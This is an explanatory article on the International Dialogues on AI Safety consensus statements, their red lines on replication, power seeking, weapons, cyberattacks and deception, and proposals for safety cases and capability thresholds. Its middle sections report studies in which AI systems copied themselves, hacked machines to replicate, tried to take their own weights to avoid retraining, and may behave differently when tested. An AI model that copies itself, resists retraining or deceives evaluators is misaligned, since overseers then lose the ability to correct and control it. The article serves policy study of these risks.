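# Calls for high-assurance safety guarantees in the International Dialogues on AI Safety statements

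## The dialogues, their statements and their signatories

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which Chinese and Western computer scientists and experts in law and policy discuss the most serious risks from artificial intelligence and sign a joint statement on how to reduce them. Five meetings took place between October 2023 and April 2026. The participants call each text a consensus statement, and it binds no government or company. Diplomats use the term "Track II dialogue" for talks like these, between experts who do not formally represent their countries. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, lists the first two IDAIS statements under that heading.

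Each of the first four statements contains some version of the demand that developers of the most advanced AI should have to show that a system is safe before they release it. With most software, companies release the product first and repair it as complaints come in.

| Meeting | Date | Hosts | Theme | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Shared understanding of the risks | Registration and audits of powerful models; developers to satisfy regulators that systems will not cross red lines |
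| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines | Five limits on AI behaviour and capability, with the onus on developers to show that systems will respect them |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good | A high-confidence safety case before the release of models above set thresholds |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception and loss of control | Safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines, safe-by-design research |
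| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled attacks | Joint action by states against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Sources differ on some of these dates. IDAIS dates the Oxford meeting, held at Ditchley Park, a country house near the city, to 31 October 2023, the day the organisers released the statement. The press release, CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), places the meeting earlier that month, and the ITU gives the exact days.

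Unlike the other statements, the London statement is mainly about people who use AI to attack computer networks or make pathogens. It covers AI systems that escape control only in a warning near the end. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) includes the full text.

### Terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change as developers release stronger ones. *Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act in ways that no one can direct or stop. The signatories distinguish it from misuse, in which a person directs the system with intent to harm.

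A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways write safety cases, and the Venice signatories had that practice in mind when they pointed to what is common in "other safety-critical engineering disciplines" in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

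A *safety guarantee* is a claim that, under stated assumptions, a stated harm cannot occur or has at most a stated probability of occurring. A developer whose system passes ten thousand tests without a failure has evidence for a safety case, but it has a guarantee only if it can also argue that the tests resemble the conditions the system will face in use.

*Formal verification* is mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a system meets a precise specification. Such a proof can support a very strong guarantee, though only about what the specification covers. An engineer can specify exactly that a program never writes outside its own memory, but it is much harder to specify exactly that a system never deceives its designers.

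### Founders and organisers

Four professors convened the first dialogue. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which aims to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

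Russell's interest in proof probably influenced the statements. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing statement, includes mathematical proof among the kinds of evidence that the signatories would accept from a developer. Yao brought a different kind of standing. His course at Tsinghua produced the founders of many of China's top technology companies, according to a New York Times report on the Venice meeting, reposted by Portside's *Sunday Science*.

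FAR.AI, a non-profit that does research on AI safety, ran the first meeting together with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, as it announced in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had worked with FAR.AI on that meeting, then co-founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series. Heide's FAR.AI profile, *Fynn Heide*, lists earlier research on Chinese AI progress and on Chinese data and technology policy.

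The Forum began as a "fiscally sponsored" project, operating under FAR.AI's legal and financial structure while it lacked charitable status. FAR.AI announced the Forum's independence on 1 May 2025 in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), although another FAR.AI page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates the split to the second half of 2024. The two organisations stayed close, and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity. According to IDAIS, the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

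The local hosts come from the same circle as the signatories. Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Huang Tiejun and Zhang HongJiang, the chairman and founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, both signed the statement that their academy hosted. Dawn Nakagawa, president of the Berggruen Institute, signed in Venice, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin initiative behind the London meeting, had already signed three times. So IDAIS is better understood as a network of people who broadly agree about the danger than as a negotiation between two camps. Their shared view makes consensus easier to reach and somewhat less surprising.

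In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels likened the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from East and West met from 1957 onwards to discuss nuclear weapons, and which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels is not a detached observer, since he edits *Noema* and co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice dialogue. He also called Venice the "first-ever consensus" between leading scientists of East and West on how to regulate AI, but the Oxford signatories had agreed on registration, audits and red lines eleven months earlier. The dialogues do resemble Pugwash in form, and the participants saw the parallel too, opening the Beijing statement with the Cold War cooperation that helped avert nuclear catastrophe.

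### How a statement comes about

The meetings last two to four days, and work on the statement takes up a large part of them. In Beijing the scientists held technical and governance sessions on the first day and agreed on a text by the end of it, which left the second day free for visitors. In Venice the first-day sessions covered early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. These discussions became the basis of the statement, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). The London group drafted and signed its text over three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

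The statements come out after the meetings end. The Venice meeting closed on 8 September 2024, and its statement came out on 16 September. The Venice text also circulated in two versions. The one Gardels printed differs in places from the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, including in the definition of a safety case. Evidently someone kept editing after a draft had been shared, or shared a draft that was not yet final.

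None of these accounts explains who writes the first draft or how the group settles disagreements. So when a statement leaves something out, an outsider cannot tell whether the signatories argued over it or never raised it.

The organisers publish each statement in English and Chinese, and the versions do not always match. In the English text from Oxford, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the red lines. In the Chinese text they *must* do so to obtain the regulators' approval, which is much closer to a licence. The English version of the London statement gives the stakes as trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the official Chinese translation gives them as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. A single word in one language is therefore not enough to establish what the scientists agreed.

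### Who signed

Nineteen people signed the Oxford statement and 24 signed the Beijing one. The Beijing figure comes from *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation with close knowledge of the Chinese scene. The Venice and Shanghai lists each have just over 30 names. A mirror copy of the IDAIS website carries the Shanghai list, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* confirms several of its names, including Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse. Seven people signed all of these four statements: the four founders, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Gleave and Heide. The founders also signed the London statement.

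Academics are the largest group of signatories. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, a Turing Award winner who received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He did not attend the Oxford dialogue, joined the Venice one remotely and attended the Shanghai one in person.

The company signatories matter more for this demand because their firms would have to meet it. Zhang Peng, founder and chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, signed in Beijing, as did Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice. Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the start-up StepFun, signed in Shanghai.

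Western companies are less well represented among the signatories. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice and Shanghai. Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, heads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and also advises Elon Musk's company xAI. No signatory of the first four statements is listed under OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, or under the Chinese companies Alibaba or DeepSeek. Judged by the signatories' seniority, the demand had stronger company backing in China than in the United States, since Zhang Peng ran the company that would have to produce the evidence and Bowman did not.

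Several other signatories work for public bodies, or close to them:

- Wei Kai directs the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that evaluates AI systems, advises on policy and helps to set standards. He signed in Shanghai together with a colleague, Hu Naying, whom Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also lists under CAICT.
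- Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, is assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for digital industry and media. Kwok-Yan Lam, executive director of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed in Beijing and Venice.
- Karine Perset, an Oxford signatory, is acting head of the division for AI and emerging digital technologies at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries.
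- Sebastian Hallensleben, who signed in Venice, chairs JTC 21, the joint committee in which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write standards for AI.

A rule requiring developers to prove safety would need people to write the standard and run the tests, and these signatories do that sort of work. However, their signatures do not commit their employers, and the original Oxford release lists Perset without a position. The organisers update the positions on the IDAIS website, so those shown may not be the ones people held when they signed. Elizabeth Seger, for example, signed in Oxford as a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but the website now lists her as a director at the think tank Demos.

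The signatories include former officials, who add political weight to the statements. Fu Ying, a former senior Chinese diplomat, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed in Venice, as did Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former California Supreme Court justice. No serving minister or serving US government official signed.

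The signatory counts slightly overstate independent support for the statements. In Venice, the signatories included four members of the Safe AI Forum's staff, Gleave from the Forum's parent organisation and Nakagawa from the host institute, who together make up nearly a fifth of the list. Not every prominent participant signed. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the Shanghai meeting that his laboratory co-hosted, but the mirrored list includes only two of his researchers, Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie.

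### Whom the scientists met

From Beijing onwards, the organisers included an audience in the programme. On the second day there, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the model developer 01.AI. FAR.AI wrote in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but did not name them or their ministries. The Financial Times, in a report reposted in Today in the Markets' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks*, interpreted the officials' presence as tacit endorsement of the forum and its results. That may be right, but attending commits officials to little, and reported enthusiasm from unnamed officials is weak evidence.

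The audience at Venice was different. FAR.AI's notice, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), describes policy experts and former heads of state joining the later part of the meeting, after the scientists had worked out the text. Robinson is the only former head of state the organisers name, and she then signed the statement herself.

IDAIS reports, again without giving names, that after their technical sessions in Shanghai the scientists took the statement to senior Chinese officials and executives of Chinese technology companies. In one well-documented meeting on 24 July 2025, the third day of the dialogue, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft, also attended.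 This meeting may not have been part of the dialogue. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes the visitors as guests of the World AI Conference, which opened in the city two days later, and does not mention IDAIS.

During the conference Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control with the officials, as he did in his public speeches that week, but notes that neither official readout specifies which AI risks they discussed.

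## Red lines and the developer's burden of proof

In September 2023, Stuart Russell was arguing that governments around the world should set red lines for AI, as Fortune (2023) reported. A red line is a behaviour or capability that nobody should allow an AI system to show or have. The Oxford statement included the idea a month later. Its signatories wrote that if a system crosses a red line, its operators must immediately shut down the system and all its copies, and that governments should cooperate to keep such shutdowns possible.

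They also wanted developers to convince regulators in advance that a system would not cross the red lines. For the most advanced models, developers would have to do this during training as well as before deployment. In CHAI's press release, Bengio asked developers to demonstrate the safety of their approach even earlier, before they train a system. Russell said that if developers fail, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

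The Oxford statement did not name any red lines. A regulator following it would have known whom to ask and when, but not what the developer had to rule out. Five months later, the Beijing statement listed five red lines. Its signatories called the list incomplete and promised to extend it at later meetings.

| Red line | What the signatories ruled out | Terms they left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself, or to create others at least as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance | "improve", "similar" |
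| Power seeking | A system that takes actions to unduly increase its power and influence | "unduly", "influence" |
| Assisting weapon development | A system that substantially increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violates the biological or chemical weapons convention | "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | "serious", "equivalent" |
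| Deception | A system able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines | "consistently" |

A single sentence further down puts the burden on developers "to convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, "such as through rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". These methods are alternatives and only examples, so a developer could rely on testing alone or offer some other kind of evidence. The strength of the requirement therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as convincing. Here the Beijing signatories were vaguer than the Oxford ones, since they did not say whom the developer has to convince. Elsewhere in the statement they gave domestic regulators the job of preventing breaches, which suggests that they still had regulators in mind.

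The loose wording may have made the statement easier to sign. Concordia AI noted that Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance, who both signed, had not previously expressed major concerns about frontier risks.

### What tests, guarantees and proofs can establish

A single success in testing is enough to show that a system *can* do something, but testing is much worse at showing that a system cannot or will not, which is what the Beijing signatories wanted developers to demonstrate. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*. Ten thousand clean tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. A system that handles a million requests a day could fail 300 times a day at that rate.

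Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and they do not when someone is trying to make the model fail. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a September 2025 post on the OECD's AI policy site, makes this point about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. People search for them deliberately, so a low average failure rate is little reassurance. Companies' tests also leave out some of what a regulator would want to know. According to the ITU, current industry testing often checks for dangerous capabilities that developers hope not to find, and does not verify that a system is safe or reliable.

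Nuclear regulators already require operators to show quantitatively that the probability of failure is extremely low before a plant runs. Engineers can do this because they know how the parts fail and how one failure leads to another. Nobody understands large language models as well, and their developers often cannot trace why a model produced a given output.

Mathematical proof would be stronger still. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, published in March 2025, Russell and eight co-authors call formal proof the "gold standard" for establishing properties of software. Russell went further in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk published by FAR.AI, saying that researchers should aim to construct systems in a way that, if done right, makes testing unnecessary. Proof has a more modest use for existing models. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, points out that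 it can sometimes settle whether code written by a model does what the model claims. Such a proof is useful, but it doesn't establish what the model will do next.

According to the OECD.AI post, the developer of a current language model "probably" could not meet the burden, for two reasons. First, the models are too opaque for anyone to make confident quantitative statements about them. Second, if someone did manage to analyse a model properly, they would probably find that it *will* cross the line, because developers train these models to imitate people, and people seek to preserve themselves and gain advantages.

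An obvious objection is that a test no developer can pass amounts to a ban. The post more or less accepts this, arguing that the required level of safety depends on what humanity needs to protect itself from, and that developers who cannot reach it should redesign their systems. Russell's "full stop" expresses the same view. But a signatory from a company could read the Beijing sentence differently, as a requirement to run rigorous tests and publish good results, which several companies would say they already do. The wording supports both readings, although the first implies something close to a moratorium and the second something close to current practice.

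### How precise each red line could be

A red line has to be defined precisely before a developer can prove anything about it. Of the five lines, those on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is *able* to do, while the one on power seeking concerns what it actually does. An evaluator can test for an ability by asking the system to use it, but to rule out a kind of conduct, the developer has to predict how the system will act in untested situations. FAR.AI's notice, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, blurs this distinction by describing all five as bans on developing systems that *can* do these things.

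**Replication or improvement.** Copying is the clearest case, since an evaluator can check whether a second working system now exists. Russell wrote in 2024 that self-replication is relatively easy to define and check for, "at least for simple attempts". He also wanted to forbid attempts even if they fail, arguing that they reveal unacceptable intent.

Self-improvement, which the signatories put under the same heading, is much harder to draw a red line for. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises a closed meeting on red lines with 76 experts in London in December 2025. Participants observed that developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, and that the process is continuous, so any limit would be arbitrary. It is also unclear what "approval and assistance" requires, since an engineer can approve an automated training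 run while giving almost no assistance.

**Power seeking.** The OECD.AI post uses this line as its example of a bad definition. The line leaves unclear whether a persuasive answer increases a system's influence, or whether a request for more computing power counts if the system needs it to finish a harmless task. The post suggests instead that a system must not take an action that gives it "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This is better because an evaluator could try to measure such a gain in capability. But "substantially", which replaces "unduly", is also open to interpretation, and an assistant that rents a bigger server on its user's instructions might still be in breach.

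The word "substantially" in the weapons red line needs a baseline. The World Economic Forum publication concedes that advice on weapons of mass destruction is difficult to define, because its effectiveness depends on what the user already knows and intends. An answer that greatly helps a novice may not help an expert at all. One workable approach is an uplift study, in which researchers compare people working alone, people working with the AI system, and the system working by itself. The Future Society recommends such studies for manipulation, and the same design would work for weapons. The study would measure how much the system increases a user's ability, but a regulator would still have to decide how large an increase is too large.

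For the red line on cyberattacks, evaluators can observe whether a system breaks into a computer without human help, but they cannot let it cause real losses, so they have to use a simulated target to infer how serious the damage would be. The World Economic Forum version, "No breaking into computer systems", drops the Beijing line's damage requirement. In August 2026, as Dong recounts, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled cyber evaluations, with no known harm. The Beijing line would probably not apply to actions that caused no harm, but the World Economic Forum version would cover any of the 19 that involved unauthorised access.

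The red line on deception protects the other four, because a system that can mislead its evaluators can pass their tests. The word "consistently" is vague, since it doesn't settle whether deceiving evaluators three times in ten would count. A more serious problem is that a perfectly deceptive system would produce the same test results as an honest one. The London participants warned that current monitoring tools may miss violations if a system behaves well under evaluation and pursues other goals in the background. Dong likewise notes that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The Beijing signatories allowed for proof by testing alone, but behavioural tests are less able to establish compliance with this fifth line than with the other four. A developer would need other evidence, such as evidence about the model's internal workings.

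### The self-replication experiments

Researchers have tested the copying part of the first red line more directly than any of the others. The best-known experiments come from Fudan University in Shanghai, where Pan Xudong and Dai Jiarun led the work. Pan later signed the Shanghai statement. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two systems, one built on a Llama model from Meta and the other on a Qwen model from Alibaba. They told each system to replicate itself and did not intervene further. A trial counted as a success if it ended with a separate, working copy. The Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine of ten. Neither refused the instruction in any trial.

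A few months later the group widened the test to 32 systems, again with ten trials each. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, report that 11 of them succeeded at least once. The best two succeeded in seven of ten trials. The smallest successful model, with about 14 billion parameters, can run on a personal computer. Systems built on generally more capable models succeeded more often (a correlation of about 0.69).

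The exact figures deserve some caution. The paper sometimes counts nine successful systems instead of 11, and it gives the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model once as 10% and once as 30%. Even without these inconsistencies, ten trials would give only rough rates. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 93%. These problems don't affect the main finding, which requires only one clean success.

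The Fudan researchers concluded that existing systems had already crossed the red line, and called for international rules on self-replication. Whether they were right depends on how one reads the line. The systems copied themselves because researchers told them to, on equipment the researchers had provided. If the red line is about systems that escape on their own initiative, the experiments fell far short of it. But the Beijing signatories wrote that no system should be "able to" copy itself without human approval and assistance, and a system that can do all the work unaided when asked has that ability. On the literal wording, the researchers have the stronger case. They also dated the ability to models released as early as June 2024, three months after the Beijing meeting.

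In a further trial, one system copied itself to another machine without being told to replicate. The researchers had given it a notice explaining that a new version would replace it because of its self-replication risk, and had asked it to keep itself running through the upgrade. The result is striking, but it is one case, and an instruction to stay running is not far from an instruction to copy.

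The disagreement with the companies is more troubling for the burden of proof. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own, more capable models on replication-related tasks and reported little risk. Pan and colleagues argue that those tests failed to draw out what the models could do, and that the companies published too little about their set-ups for outsiders to check. The results do not strictly contradict each other, since the tasks were not identical and the Fudan group used models that anyone can download, because a copy of a closed model would still depend on the developer's servers. But they show how much a reassuring result can depend on choices that the developer makes and does not disclose.

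Newer tests are harder, and models do better on them. In a test by Palisade Research, models had to break into the target machine before copying anything to it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, completed the task in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which were more than half of GPT-5.4's runs. The closed models copied an open model's weights, not their own. But an open model from Alibaba that copied itself also reached 33%, and in one run its copies spread in sequence to three further machines without any human action after the first instruction. The targets were deliberately easy and had none of the defences that a real company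 would have.

These results all measure the ability to replicate. Air and colleagues also cite evidence on whether systems try to replicate unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute saw the success rate in its own replication tests rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but recorded no spontaneous attempts. In another experiment, Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to take its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control group. Russell's version of the red line forbids attempts, so by that standard this experiment is more worrying than any of the success rates.

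Companies have meanwhile relaxed their own rules on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. Nobody could impose the Oxford signatories' prescribed shutdown on the open models in these experiments, because anyone may have a copy.

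### Attempts to redraw the lines

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had signed the Oxford statement, but was not satisfied with the Beijing list. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, describe the five lines as "somewhat ad hoc", with no theory to explain why the signatories chose these and not others, though they accept that the list was a first step. Their own starting point is a simple model of how an AI catastrophe unfolds: something triggers a failure, the system starts to do harm, and the harm escalates until it threatens everyone. Red lines should interrupt this sequence at each stage. They propose that AI systems must not:

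- bypass effective human oversight;
- help anyone to take actions that deliberately target the mass of people without their consent;
- change the operating rules of infrastructure or environmental management without authorisation;
- do independent research on technologies that do not benefit humanity.

The second of these covers cases that the Beijing list lacks, such as mass surveillance or manipulation by whoever controls the system. The framework also gives a reason for each line, which would help a regulator faced with a new case. But it is a weaker standard of proof. By the framework's own account, "critical decisions", on which the oversight rule depends, and the class of non-beneficial technologies both still need definitions. Self-replication, the one item that evaluators can readily check, is no longer listed separately and falls under the rule about research.

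Russell and his World Economic Forum co-authors instead look for lines that a regulator could enforce. They propose that a good red line is clear enough to measure, forbids something obviously unacceptable, and applies everywhere. It should also be hard to comply with, so that a simple output filter is not enough and developers have to improve their safety engineering. They assess nine candidates, including bans on self-replication, breaking into computers, impersonating a human and defaming real people, and admit that several fail their criteria. Defamation law, for example, differs between countries.

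Their list is easier to test than the Beijing one, but it omits power seeking, self-improvement and the deception of regulators, which are among the IDAIS signatories' central fears. A ban on impersonating humans is much easier to check but much less likely to prevent a catastrophe. Those who proposed the list would presumably answer that it is only a starting point, and that a developer who learned to guarantee even a modest property of a powerful model would have learned something useful for guaranteeing harder ones. That seems plausible, but no one has yet shown that such methods carry over.

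The OECD.AI post, written in support of a 2025 campaign for international red lines, suggests a way to keep the broader lines. Regulators and experts would first describe what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then work through the cases in between until few remain unclear, much as courts refine vague legal terms. This process takes time, and the Beijing signatories wanted working definitions before there was "a meaningful risk" of a system crossing the lines. It also requires agreement on who decides the cases. Dong, writing from Tsinghua, argues that terms such as "frontier threshold" and "safety case" already also serve as tools of American industrial policy, and expects countries to keep disputing where red lines should go even if the technical means of checking them improve.

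## Thresholds: when stronger assurance is required

Regulators need to act before a model reaches a red line, because no model should reach one. The Venice statement therefore adds an earlier line, the early-warning threshold, defined as a level of capability indicating that a model may cross a red line or come close to one. Exceeding the threshold is not necessarily a violation, but the developer must then provide much stronger evidence of safety before going further.

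The idea was circulating before the Venice signatories met in September 2024. Around the AI Seoul Summit that May, Concordia AI proposed an international network that would keep testing models for early-warning indicators, to detect when a model anywhere was approaching a red line. Ministers at the summit accepted that their countries had a role in identifying thresholds at which the risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations", as the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* records. In July, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory suggested adding yellow warning lines alongside the red ones. The Venice signatories went further by setting out what a developer would have to do on each side of the line.

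### The Venice scheme, step by step

The scheme starts with registration. The Oxford statement (IDAIS, 2023) recommended that governments register the creation, sale or use of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies. The Beijing statement extended this to training runs and allowed governments to set the threshold in compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. This was a practical improvement, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts but can measure capability only once a model exists. The Venice statement included registration in a minimum set of measures that a new international body would press every state to adopt.

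States would then require developers to test their models regularly for concerning capabilities, with independent auditors checking the results. Limited testing would be enough for models below the early-warning threshold, but if a model exceeds it, the developer would have to submit a high-confidence safety case. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it.

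The Venice statement uses weaker language for stricter measures. States "should mandate" testing but only "could require" expert approval. A government could therefore arguably follow the statement by collecting safety cases without ever having an outside expert approve one.

The signatories did not discuss how the words "further training" affect where the threshold can be set. A model's capability grows as it trains, so the developer has to stop and test at intervals, and the threshold has to be far enough below the red line that the model cannot pass both between tests. Suppose a regulator could score capability on a single scale, with the red line at *R*. If a model can gain at most *g* between tests, and a test can underrate it by at most *e*, the threshold can be no higher than *R* − *g* − *e*. Less frequent or less accurate testing therefore requires a lower threshold, which brings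 more models under the strict rules. In practice *e* is probably large. The dispute between the Fudan researchers and the companies over self-replication was mostly about how hard the testers had tried to elicit the ability.

The threshold measures capability, which suits the red lines on replication and cyberattacks, but it cannot detect the conduct covered by the red line on power-seeking. A regulator applying the scheme has to assume that a model below the threshold is too weak for its conduct to matter much.

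Developers also have an incentive to score low, because a low score spares them the safety case. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts warned that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. Most of them agreed that a company that breaches a threshold should tell the public and key stakeholders, but they disagreed on what else it should do. The Venice signatories did say how a company should respond. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site about discussions at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, still lists how to respond to a breach and how to prevent gaming as open questions.

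### Proportionality

The Venice statement comes closest to saying that the strength of a guarantee should be proportional to the risk, but it only implies this, through a scale with two steps. The version that Gardels printed has developers demonstrate "a low probability of harm" and doesn't specify how low. The phrase "proportional to risk" does not appear in the Oxford, Beijing, Venice or London statements. The Oxford signatories asked for earlier proof from developers of the most advanced models. The Beijing signatories tied registration to a threshold but put the same burden of proof on every developer. In IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers summarise the Shanghai demand as rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring for "advanced AI models", again with no sliding scale.

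One way to make the principle exact is to accept the same expected loss from every hazard. If an accident would kill *N* people and has probability *p* of happening in a given year, the expected loss is *pN* deaths a year. If society accepts one expected death a year from each hazard, *p* can be at most 1/*N*. That is 1 in 10 for an accident that kills ten people, and 1 in a million for one that kills a million.

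| Deaths in one accident | Tolerated probability per year | Accident-free years needed to demonstrate it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |
| 8 billion (roughly everyone) | 1 in 8 billion | about 24 billion |

The last column applies the 3/*n* rule for clean tests to accident-free years. A developer can collect years of experience faster by running many copies of a model at once. But the copies share the same flaws, so a million copies running for three years provide far less evidence than three million independent years. Experience can therefore show that small accidents are rare enough, but not that catastrophes are.

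The remaining method is calculation, as in a nuclear safety case, but the calculation may be wrong. Suppose an analyst puts the annual probability of a million deaths at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Toby Ord, who later signed the Beijing statement, made this argument with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The problem is serious for AI because a 1% chance of a mistake would be a very optimistic figure for any current analysis of a large language model.

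The equal-loss rule also treats a million deaths in one catastrophe as no worse than a million deaths in separate accidents. Many people would reject that. Engineers learn from small accidents and regulators tighten the rules afterwards, but a society may not recover from a very large one, and extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. A regulator could therefore make the tolerated probability inversely proportional to the *square* of the harm. If the limit stays at 1 in 10 for ten deaths, it drops to 1 in 100 billion for a million deaths. No developer could produce credible evidence of a probability that low, so the stricter rule would in practice be a ban.

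Even the milder limit has to apply to the combined risk from all models. If a hundred models could each cause the same catastrophe, each can have only about a hundredth of the limit, or 1 in 100 million. Someone would have to add up the risks from different models. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* points out that organisations rate risk in different and sometimes incompatible ways, which makes it hard to see how much each system and developer contributes to the total. It argues for standard tiers, partly so that the public can see what level of risk society is accepting. The figure of one death a year used above is only an illustration, and choosing the real figure would be a political decision.

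This helps explain why the Venice signatories based their threshold on capabilities instead of probabilities. Nobody can measure the annual chance that a model will contribute to a pandemic, but an evaluator can measure whether it gives useful help with laboratory work. The experts surveyed by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative saw problems with both approaches. In their view, there are no reliable methods for estimating risk, and current model evaluations are too limited to show clearly whether a model has passed a capability threshold. The second problem looks easier to solve, since evaluators can improve a test and run it again.

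### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

The most detailed Chinese attempt to put warning lines and red lines into practice is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guideline for developers of general-purpose models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the hosts of the Shanghai dialogue, released it with Concordia AI in the same week as that meeting. The framework covers seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled autonomous AI research, strategic deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between systems. These areas largely overlap with the Beijing red lines, but the framework adds persuasion and collusion and has no separate heading for power seeking.

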